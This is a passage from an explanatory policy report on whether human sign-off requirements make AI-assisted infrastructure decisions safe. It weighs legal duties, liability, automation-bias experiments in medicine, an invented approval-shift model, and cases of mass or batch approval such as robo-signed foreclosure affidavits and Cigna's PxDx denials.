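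Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must actually be allowed, and able in practice, to act on an independent judgment in the time available.

### An older duty to find things out

English courts developed a similar idea in public law long before AI. In *Tameside*, a case reported in 1977, the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected majority wanted to abandon. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to learn the facts needed to answer the right question. Lawyers still call the duty to take such steps the *Tameside* duty.

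*AI in local decision-making*, advice from the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the duty to councils that use AI. A council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where an important input came from, why it was relevant or how good it was. The argument seems sound, and unlike the data protection rules, it doesn't depend on the decision being about a person. A public authority would therefore have to make reasonable inquiries about a gas company's AI-generated plan before approving it.

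The duty binds public bodies, so it would not normally apply to an engineer at a private utility. English courts also let the public body decide how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if that decision was unreasonable. An official who asked nothing about the AI system's data would probably breach the duty, but one who asked a few questions and accepted vague answers might not.

### Five tests of a real approval

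These sources come from different areas of law, and none contains a complete test for infrastructure. Together, they cover the approver's information, competence, time and authority to refuse, and whether the approver used that authority. The table applies each test to the engineer who must approve a higher maximum pressure.

| Test | Main support | For the pressure plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | *Tameside*; the parliamentary committee; ICO | The engineer knows which sensors the forecast used and can check them against other records |
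| **Competence** | EU guidelines that Metikoš cites; ICO | The engineer understands this network and the AI system's known weaknesses |
| **Time** | Crick; in part ICO | The plan arrives early enough for the engineer to check it before work starts |
| **Authority to refuse** | The same EU guidelines; ICO; Crick | The engineer can reject the plan, and a manager can't simply find another signer |
| **Actual use** | The Amsterdam court; ICO | A record shows what the engineer checked and why the plan passed |

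The test of whether the approver had enough time has the weakest legal support. The ICO's draft requires the review to come before the decision takes effect but sets no minimum length, so a ten-second review could meet that requirement. Only Crick asks whether the reviewer has enough time, and he is describing good engineering practice rather than a legal requirement. A legislature that wanted to guarantee approvers enough time would have to write that into the law, as California's SB 1011 did before a committee removed the provision.

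An engineer who examines 50 good plans and approves them all has used the authority to refuse each time, and does not need to reject a few to look independent. But the same record could come from an engineer who approved all 50 unread, which is why the Amsterdam court wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed. Patients suing the American health insurer Cigna make a similar complaint, alleging that its doctors signed denials in bulk.

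### The moral crumple zone

An approval can fail all five tests and still have a person's name on it, and that person is easy to blame if the decision causes harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even when that human had little control over what happened.

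One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which many people blamed the operators. A light in the control room had led them to think a relief valve was closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The valve had stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on instruments that somebody else had designed.

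A sign-off requirement could shift the blame for a system's failure onto the person who approved the decision, because it identifies that person before anything has gone wrong. The utility and the AI supplier could both point to the signature, and would have less reason to improve the system.

The usual argument for personal liability is that it makes approvers careful. Engineers who could lose their licences have a reason to ask for missing drawings, take another day or refuse to sign. Liability also helps them resist an impatient manager, who may care little about their doubts but can hardly ask them to risk their careers. And because the licensing board is outside the company, the company can't remove the threat when a project runs late.

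The Hyatt Regency case supports this reply. Jack Gillum ran the engineering firm and could have had the connections checked, so he was not a crumple zone. Holding him responsible showed other engineers that they had to check what they seal. The Merrimack Valley case is harder, because punishing the field engineer more severely would not have put the missing sensing lines on his drawings.

Liability can make people more careful only about things they can affect. If an AI system produces 300 plans a day for one engineer, the engineer won't have time to read them all, even under threat of losing a licence. The engineer may refuse nearly everything, which makes the system useless, or sign plans without reading them properly, or find another job. A company might then fill the post with someone who worries less about liability. The argument that liability makes approvers careful is therefore a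 good one only when they have real control.

### Tying fault to control

In a 2026 paper on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that a signature does not show who controlled a decision. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), courts should ask whether the person had a "material capacity to control" the AI-assisted process and whether they used it.

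The paper sets four conditions for such control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. These overlap heavily with the tests above, though time is not a separate condition. Silva Urdaneta treats good records as evidence of control rather than a condition of it, which makes sense because an engineer who kept poor notes may still have been in charge.

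Two further requirements limit who has to pay. First, the careless review must have caused the harm. If an engineer approved the pressure plan unread, but the records were so incomplete that a careful reader would have approved it too, the engineer was at fault but does not have to pay. Where it is uncertain whether a careful review would have prevented the harm, courts in some countries can award compensation for the lost chance of preventing it. If a proper review would have had a 40% chance of stopping the plan, and the damage came to €10 million, the award would be about €4 million.

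Second, an approver's lack of control does not automatically shift liability to the organisation that used the AI system or the one that supplied it. A court would have to determine who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act could help the court decide what a careful company would have done, but in Silva Urdaneta's view, breaching them should not by itself establish civil liability.

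Basing liability on who controlled the decision is fairer than basing it on who signed, but it will be slower and more expensive. Establishing who controlled an AI-assisted decision may take years of expert evidence, much of it held by the utility and the supplier.

It is also hard to reconcile with responsible charge, under which an engineer's lack of control over sealed work is a breach, not a defence. The two approaches are compatible if courts treat signing as a separate act, because an engineer who may have had no control over the AI system's plan still controlled whether to sign it. That is true only if the engineer had a real option to refuse, which the criteria deleted from SB 1011 would have protected.

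### Engineer, utility and supplier

Suppose the engineer approves the AI system's plan to raise the maximum pressure, an old section of main fails, and a house burns down. Who should pay depends on details that the engineer's stamp doesn't record.

In one version, the engineer had two weeks, complete records and the freedom to decide, but never opened the file. The engineer had control under all of Silva Urdaneta's conditions but didn't use it. If a careful reading would have revealed the weak section, the engineer is at fault and could also face the licensing board. The residents would probably still sue the gas company, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work and have more money. After the Merrimack Valley explosions, Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid a $53 million fine.

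If instead the engineer had ten minutes for each plan, the company's map left out the weak section, and managers kept a tally of rejections, most of the fault would be the gas company's, because it controlled all of these conditions. The engineer might still be criticised for signing, but a court that put the whole loss on the engineer would do what Elish warns against.

In a third version, the engineer and the company did their jobs, but the AI system had read a sensor on an abandoned pipe and displayed the reading as current. If the supplier designed the system without a way to detect this, the supplier controlled the cause of the error. The supplier would probably reply that its manual told users to verify every reading, a defence that is stronger if users had a practical way to do so.

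The residents' chances against the supplier would depend on where they lived. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but that EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. The new directive requires companies to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the supplier can try to rebut the presumption.

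The directive counts software as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Another party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes them, so the engineer's signature would not protect the supplier from the residents' claim. But the directive covers only individuals, so the gas company would have to recover its own losses under its contract with the supplier.

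Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks that until the AI Act's duties begin in December 2027, contracts will also have to settle whether human oversight is real. That gives utilities some bargaining power. For example, a gas company could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier accepted liability for faults that a competent engineer could not have found.

The EU directive doesn't apply in Massachusetts, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The state's civil penalties punish the gas company but do not compensate the residents. If the engineer, the company and the supplier had all been reasonably careful, a rule based on fault could leave the residents with nothing. A legislature could prevent that by requiring the utility to compensate them regardless of fault and letting it seek the money from the supplier. The engineer's signature would still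 matter for the licence and for any claim between the companies, but the residents would not have to wait for a court to decide its legal effect.

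## How often do human approvers catch a machine's errors?

A signature makes the approver answerable for a decision, but it prevents harm only if they notice when the machine's proposal is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this in medicine, by showing doctors a diagnosis from software and recording whether they accept it. The doctors caught between about a fifth and two-thirds of the software's errors, depending on the experiment.

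### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked at MRI scans and decided whether a knee ligament had torn. Each judged the same 200 cases twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The system raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 diagnoses with it. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the system was wrong and the clinician judged the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

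Bauer cites the 45.5% as an example of a failure that Article 14 of the EU AI Act anticipates but cannot prevent. The figure is a share of the clinicians' remaining mistakes, not the share of the system's errors that got past them. The detailed results allow a rough estimate of the latter. The system was wrong in about 9% of the diagnoses, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in about 67% of those cases. Without the system they were right in about 77% of the same cases, so seeing a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Part of that drop may be chance, because a clinician who reads a scan twice will sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading.

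The system misled specialists less often, about 1.6 times each in 200 cases, compared with 4.5 times for orthopaedic doctors without training in sports medicine. The screen showed the system's confidence, and the researchers had warned all the clinicians not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. Clinicians still made many of these mistakes when the displayed confidence was only 25%.

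The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the system had misled them. This is a problem for any law that relies on approvers to declare that they used their own judgment, because an approver could make that declaration honestly and be wrong.

### Deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly chose half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

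Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

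Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment that Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
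|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. The researchers supplied the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A product that was wrong in 30% of cases would also lose its users' trust fairly quickly. But the early run of correct answers is realistic, because an AI system in a control room would normally have to perform well for months before anyone let it propose important actions.

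### What carries over to control rooms

There seems to be much less evidence about industrial operators than about doctors. Abbas and colleagues studied AI support in control rooms in 2025, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes their work in a review. Any estimate of how often a grid or reactor operator would catch a machine's errors is therefore partly a guess based on other fields.

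Two papers give reason to expect trained operators to do better than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in questions such as whether a criminal will reoffend. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper suggests that training and familiarity help, but adds that senior officers' decisions about how to use AI can cause accidents even when individual operators are careful.

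In the medical experiments, as in a sign-off, a qualified person sees a machine's answer and decides whether to accept it, though the available evidence differs. A radiologist has the whole image on the screen, while a gas engineer may be looking at a map that omits the sensing lines. Hospitals can also compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy, so doctors can learn from their mistakes. But if a grid operator refuses a proposal to reroute power, nobody may ever know whether it would have worked.

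Operators have some advantages too. They can often watch the effect of an action and reverse it, and they risk losing their licences. But no experiment reproduces years of approving proposals that are nearly always right.

### Why approvers miss errors

Psychologists studied these failures in aviation long before modern AI. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows an automated instruction that is wrong. Wilson and colleagues trace related work on cockpits, including Billings's 1991 account of "management by consent", in which the aircraft's automation needs the pilot's agreement. Billings expected this to keep pilots aware of what the aircraft was doing. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris examined how people perform poorly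 once automation has taken them "out of the loop".

The simplest reason approvers miss errors is that they become less vigilant. If 99 proposals in 100 are good, close reading nearly always ends in approval, so people gradually read less closely. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that approvers who check only what the software highlights could miss errors elsewhere.

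Anchoring works differently, in that an approver who starts from a finished plan tends to look for reasons to reject it and may never ask what they would have done themselves. This happens with human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior engineer who checks a colleague's drawings has the same weakness, but with AI there are more drawings to check.

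Approvers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. At four Polish endoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. If further studies confirm the finding, a utility would have to make its approvers practise without the AI system, much as Montana's original bill would have made plants rehearse running without it.

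### A shift with 200 proposals

This example uses invented numbers to show how these pressures might build up in a control room. Suppose an AI system sends one approver 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift, and 1% are wrong. Suppose also that the approver catches half of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good proposals** | 194 | 4 | 198 |
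| **Wrong proposals** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 195 | 5 | 200 |

The approver reviews 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift, which leaves 3.6 minutes for each if they take no breaks. They let one wrong proposal through per shift, or about 730 a year with two shifts a day. They approve 98% of the good proposals, but only one in five of their refusals is justified.

More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the approver catches, and *f* the share of good proposals that the approver refuses. The share of refusals that are justified is then *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*). When *e* is very small, good proposals outnumber wrong ones so heavily that most refusals are of good proposals, even if *f* is low.

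Four in five refusals turn out to have been unnecessary, and they cause a delay, an argument with a colleague or a note from a manager. A justified refusal may bring the approver no reward, because the accident it prevented never happens. An approved error may go unnoticed for months, or forever. Approvers who learn from this experience will refuse less often.

A manager who promoted staff on a simple measure such as accuracy would also favor someone who approved everything unread. That person would be right on 198 proposals out of 200, or 99%, while our approver is right on 195, or 97.5%.

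A more accurate AI system makes this worse. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the approver behaves as before, one error gets through every ten shifts. That is a real improvement, but only about one refusal in 41 is justified, and few people would keep refusing when so few of their refusals were right. AI agents that ask their users to approve each step can create the same pattern within minutes.

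The refusals can still be worthwhile. If each mistaken refusal causes an hour's delay and the wrong proposal would have blown up a gas main, preventing the explosion justifies four delays. But the approver has to deal with the delays every day, while the people who benefit never hear about the accident that was prevented.

The least certain assumption is that approvers catch half of the errors. That rate is within the range found in the medical experiments, but the machines in those experiments were wrong far more often than 1% of the time, and people probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

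### Swedish radiologists who did better with AI

A large Swedish trial points the other way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Slightly fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance.

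The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI (61,248) than without it (109,692), according to an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score up to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks until the end of the reading. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so their first look was not fully independent.

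Several other features probably helped. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They could check a mark in seconds by looking at that part of the image, and could send difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The trial compared the whole arrangement with standard practice, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

The order of work may be the most important difference from a typical sign-off rule. The Swedish radiologists examined the evidence themselves, then the AI system pointed to what they might have overlooked. Under most proposals for infrastructure, the AI system would do the work and a person would look for its mistakes. A gas company following the Swedish arrangement would have its engineer write the plan and the AI system check it for missing sensing lines.

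The trial also measured how many cancers the radiologists found, not how many of the system's errors they caught. Radiologists could miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks, as the eye-tracking study suggests, and still find more cancers overall.

Radiologists in a German study did not accept everything the software proposed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women. After a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious, the software raised an alert if it classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted turned out to have cancer.

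Fewer than one accepted alert in five led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to the approver's rate of justified refusals in the invented shift. Screening programmes expect many false alarms, and the main consequence of one is a discussion or a further examination, so the low rate did not make the alerts a failure. A utility could likewise plan for most refusals to be unnecessary and have somebody ready to take a second look.

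The same study is less encouraging about how well radiologists check results the software calls "normal". In the AI group, the software gave 154,891 mammograms this label. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each of them, against 30 seconds on those without a label, and found 20 cancers among them, out of 1,679 in the whole group. The results do not show whether the software missed few cancers or the radiologists looked too briefly to find the ones it missed. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, and the company that makes it took part in the study, so the Swedish trial is better evidence that AI improves detection.

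### Remedies for inattention

Many proposed remedies have had little testing. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies and seldom assessed whether the remedies worked.

Approvers could **judge before seeing the machine's answer**. Both screening programmes did a version of this. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested a related idea on pilots, comparing software that recommends a decision with software that supports the pilot's thinking throughout. Its results challenge the usual assumption that AI support should centre on a recommendation. Nobody in a control room can work out a plan for rerouting power in 3.6 minutes and then compare it with the software's, but an approver could judge first on the few most dangerous proposals, or on a random sample.

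BrainFacts describes research on AI-assisted hiring in which people chose better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of a single score. *Check the box!*, also a study of hiring, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified the system's output. This suggests that the gas engineer would decide better with separate gauge readings than with a green light marked "safe".

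Explanations from an AI system do little to help people catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when the predictions came with explanations.

Telling people they were responsible for the final hiring decision did not help, according to BrainFacts. This is some evidence against the argument that liability makes approvers careful. But an on-screen reminder is much weaker than the threat of losing a licence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

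**Warnings about particular answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the Pakistani trial, three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. A utility could add such a light cheaply, but it would be of little use if all the models relied on the same faulty map.

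**Withholding doubtful answers.** Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of having their system show no diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. It would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, and corrected them 806 times instead of 833. Total mistakes would have fallen by less, from 290 to 265. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation, found that withholding answers helped when the human was more accurate than the machine, but not when the machine was more accurate. A utility would therefore need to know whether the human or the machine was more accurate at each kind of decision.

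**Planted errors.** Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A utility could do the same with proposals. Suppose it adds eight wrong proposals to the 200 in the invented shift, which already include two real errors. If the approver still catches half of the errors, five refusals are now correct and four are mistaken, so most refusals are right. The utility also learns the catch rate, which it could not estimate from the real errors alone because there are so few and it may not discover them.

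There seems to be no published trial of planting errors to reduce automation bias among people who approve AI decisions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Planting errors is also risky because the control software must block a planted proposal if the approver accepts it. Approvers may become good at spotting fakes while still missing real errors, and the people who write the fakes can only include mistakes they have thought of.

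### When a second approver helps

Two approvers who each miss half of the errors will together miss a quarter of them (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) only if their misses are independent. That is, the second approver must be just as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as any other error.

Suppose the AI system makes 100 errors and each of two approvers misses 50. If their misses are independent, the second approver catches half of the 50 that the first missed, and 25 remain. Now suppose neither approver can detect 30 of the errors because the company's map is wrong, and each also misses 20 of the other 70. Even if their misses among those 70 are independent, about six get past both, so about 36 errors remain. If the approvers have the same training and habits and miss exactly the same errors, all 50 remain.

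Mammography gives a rough test of whether two readers miss cancers independently. If they did, adding the second would increase the number found by a proportion equal to one reader's miss rate. (If each misses a share *m*, together they find 1 − *m*², which is 1 + *m* times what one finds alone.) In the Swedish trial, two radiologists without AI missed about 26% of cancers, and one radiologist alone could hardly miss fewer. If their misses were independent, the second reader would therefore add at least 26%, but estimates of the actual gain are about 6–15%. Some cancers are probably invisible on any mammogram, so both readers miss them.

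A machine can also check human decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. A high enough score from the system sent the case to a meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. With the system as a third reader, the programme found 269 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists alone.

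A second approver also adds mistaken refusals. If either of two independent approvers can stop a proposal in the invented shift, they catch 1.5 of the two errors on average but refuse about eight good proposals, so only one refusal in six is justified. Screening programmes limit this problem by sending disagreements to a meeting, and a utility could do the same when there is time. It would also have to keep each approver from seeing the other's decision before making their own. When two signatures are required, each approver may assume the other has checked, as happened at Columbia Gas.

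### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, objects to human oversight rules for reasons beyond the loss of accountability. He thinks legislators rely on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules don't make algorithms safer. Green concludes that such policies instead "legitimize" flawed algorithms in government.

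In infrastructure, a sign-off law could therefore leave the public worse off than no law at all. A regulator might reject an AI system that makes two dangerous proposals per shift, but accept it once the utility promises that an engineer will have to approve every proposal. In the invented example, the engineer's review removes only half of the danger.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than the people. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed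 to use much of what the model could offer.

Approval may still be useful despite these averages. In the knee experiment, the clinicians and the AI system together were more accurate than either alone. A sign-off rule also has the narrower purpose of preventing catastrophic errors, which can matter more than average accuracy. An approver who refuses four good proposals and one catastrophic one lowers the average but may save lives.

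The best reply to Green is that the law can require the conditions under which people do catch errors. The reviewer criteria deleted from California's SB 1011 would have done this. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians need similar conditions to supervise an AI system. Similarly, according to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines would not let a company escape the AI Act's high-risk category by adding a person who cannot actually overturn the system's output.

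Bauer also identifies the weakness in this reply, which is that a regulator can see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would notice a bad proposal. The ability to notice one fades when the system works well. A utility could therefore meet every written condition and still have approvers who miss most errors.

A regulator could address this by testing the approver and the AI system together, on realistic cases that include wrong proposals, before it accepts the approval as a safeguard. This concedes much of Green's point, because the regulator would give no weight to an untested approver when deciding whether to allow the system. Testing would also be expensive, and it can't reproduce the boredom of reviewing the 190th proposal on a night shift. But some of the necessary testing programs already exist. For example, the NRC could expand the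 yearly operating test for reactor operators to include simulator exercises in which the software recommends the wrong action.

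## What happens when approvals are automated?

The doctors in the experiments missed errors while they were looking for them. An employer can also arrange the work so that approvers hardly look, or so that software approves for them. This usually takes one of four forms:

- **Mass signing:** a person signs document after document without reading them.
- **Batch approval:** a person approves many decisions with a single action, such as a click.
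- **Standing approval:** a person approves a rule in advance, and whatever fits the rule goes ahead.
- **Software approval:** a program decides on the person's behalf whether to approve.

Suppose a gas company's AI system produces 300 pressure plans a day, and an engineer must sign off on them. The engineer could approve each plan without reading it, approve all 300 with one click, approve in advance any pressure increase below 2%, or leave the approvals to a second AI system. Whether a sign-off law forbids these shortcuts depends on what it requires the approver to do.

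| | "A licensed person must approve the action" | "A human must review and approve each action" | Responsible charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass signing** | Arguably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Batch approval** | Allowed | Allowed if the person reviews every action | Allowed if the engineer directed every plan |
| **Standing approval** | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden for plans that don't exist yet |
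| **Software approval** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The NRC's emergency rule for reactors uses only the word "approve", while California's SB 833 would have required review as well. The table is based on the laws' literal wording. A court could still hold that someone who signed a plan without reading it had not approved it, much as the Amsterdam court treated Uber's reviews as symbolic.

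### Mass signing: the foreclosure affidavits

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the borrower's records. After 2007, so many home loans failed that the companies collecting payments needed far more affidavits than their staff could properly prepare. Employees signed affidavits about records they had not read, a practice the press called "robo-signing".

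Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he had done nothing else in a 40-hour week, he would have had about a minute for each. He said he read little beyond the sums owed, and he did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had.

The courts did not notice, because a false affidavit looks like a true one. The practice came to national attention largely through Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who was volunteering for homeowners in Maine. He saw in the file of one borrower, Nicolle Bradbury, that Stephan's job title was "limited signing officer", which suggested that signing was most of the job. Cox questioned him under oath in June 2010. By September GMAC had halted evictions in 23 states, and other large banks soon paused foreclosures.

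In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. About $1.5 billion was for payments to borrowers who had lost their homes, and most of the rest was relief for people who still had loans. The servicers also had to base affidavits on a personal review of the records, employ enough trained staff, and stop paying people by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor checked their compliance.

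The law already clearly prohibited mass signing, because each affidavit stated that the signer had personal knowledge, and lying under oath is a crime. Adding "after careful personal review" to an engineer's stamp would therefore achieve little unless someone could check that the review took place. Mass signing probably continued for years without obvious trouble partly because many of the borrowers really were behind on their payments, so an unread affidavit was often right about the debt. An unread plan from a good AI system would usually be safe too, so engineers could also approve plans unread for years without obvious trouble.

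Requiring approvers to record their reasons is a common proposal for preventing automated approvals. But affidavits are recorded reasons too, and mortgage servicers turned them into templates. An engineer could now evade the requirement more easily by asking a language model for 300 plausible reasons, all worded differently. It would be harder to fake an answer that the engineer can get only by looking, such as the reading on a gauge that the AI system cannot access.

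### Batch approval: Cigna's denials

California has a sign-off rule for health insurers, much like the Washington State law that Khan describes. Only a licensed physician or licensed health care professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had doctors sign such refusals, and a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined how they did it.

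Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of certain tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it accepts each one. The system can automatically approve payment for claims that match the list, and it sends the others to one of the company's doctors for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of the doctors said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

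Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 40 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

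One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency and had found one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and decided that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

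Cigna called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company says that the system speeds up payment and that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they sign. It also says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not prove the patients' case even if it were correct. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

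Part of this defence is reasonable. If the policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor will reach the same answer whether they look at the code for a second or for ten minutes. Whoever wrote the list made the real decision, as in the British regulator's example of a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. But under California's rule, the question is whether the care was medically necessary for a patient, and the vitamin D case shows that a list of codes can get that wrong.

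Patients sued in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, he found that the algorithm, not the doctors, had denied the claims, and that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. California's rule does not mention batches or minimum times. He based his finding on the ordinary meaning of who "denies" a claim.

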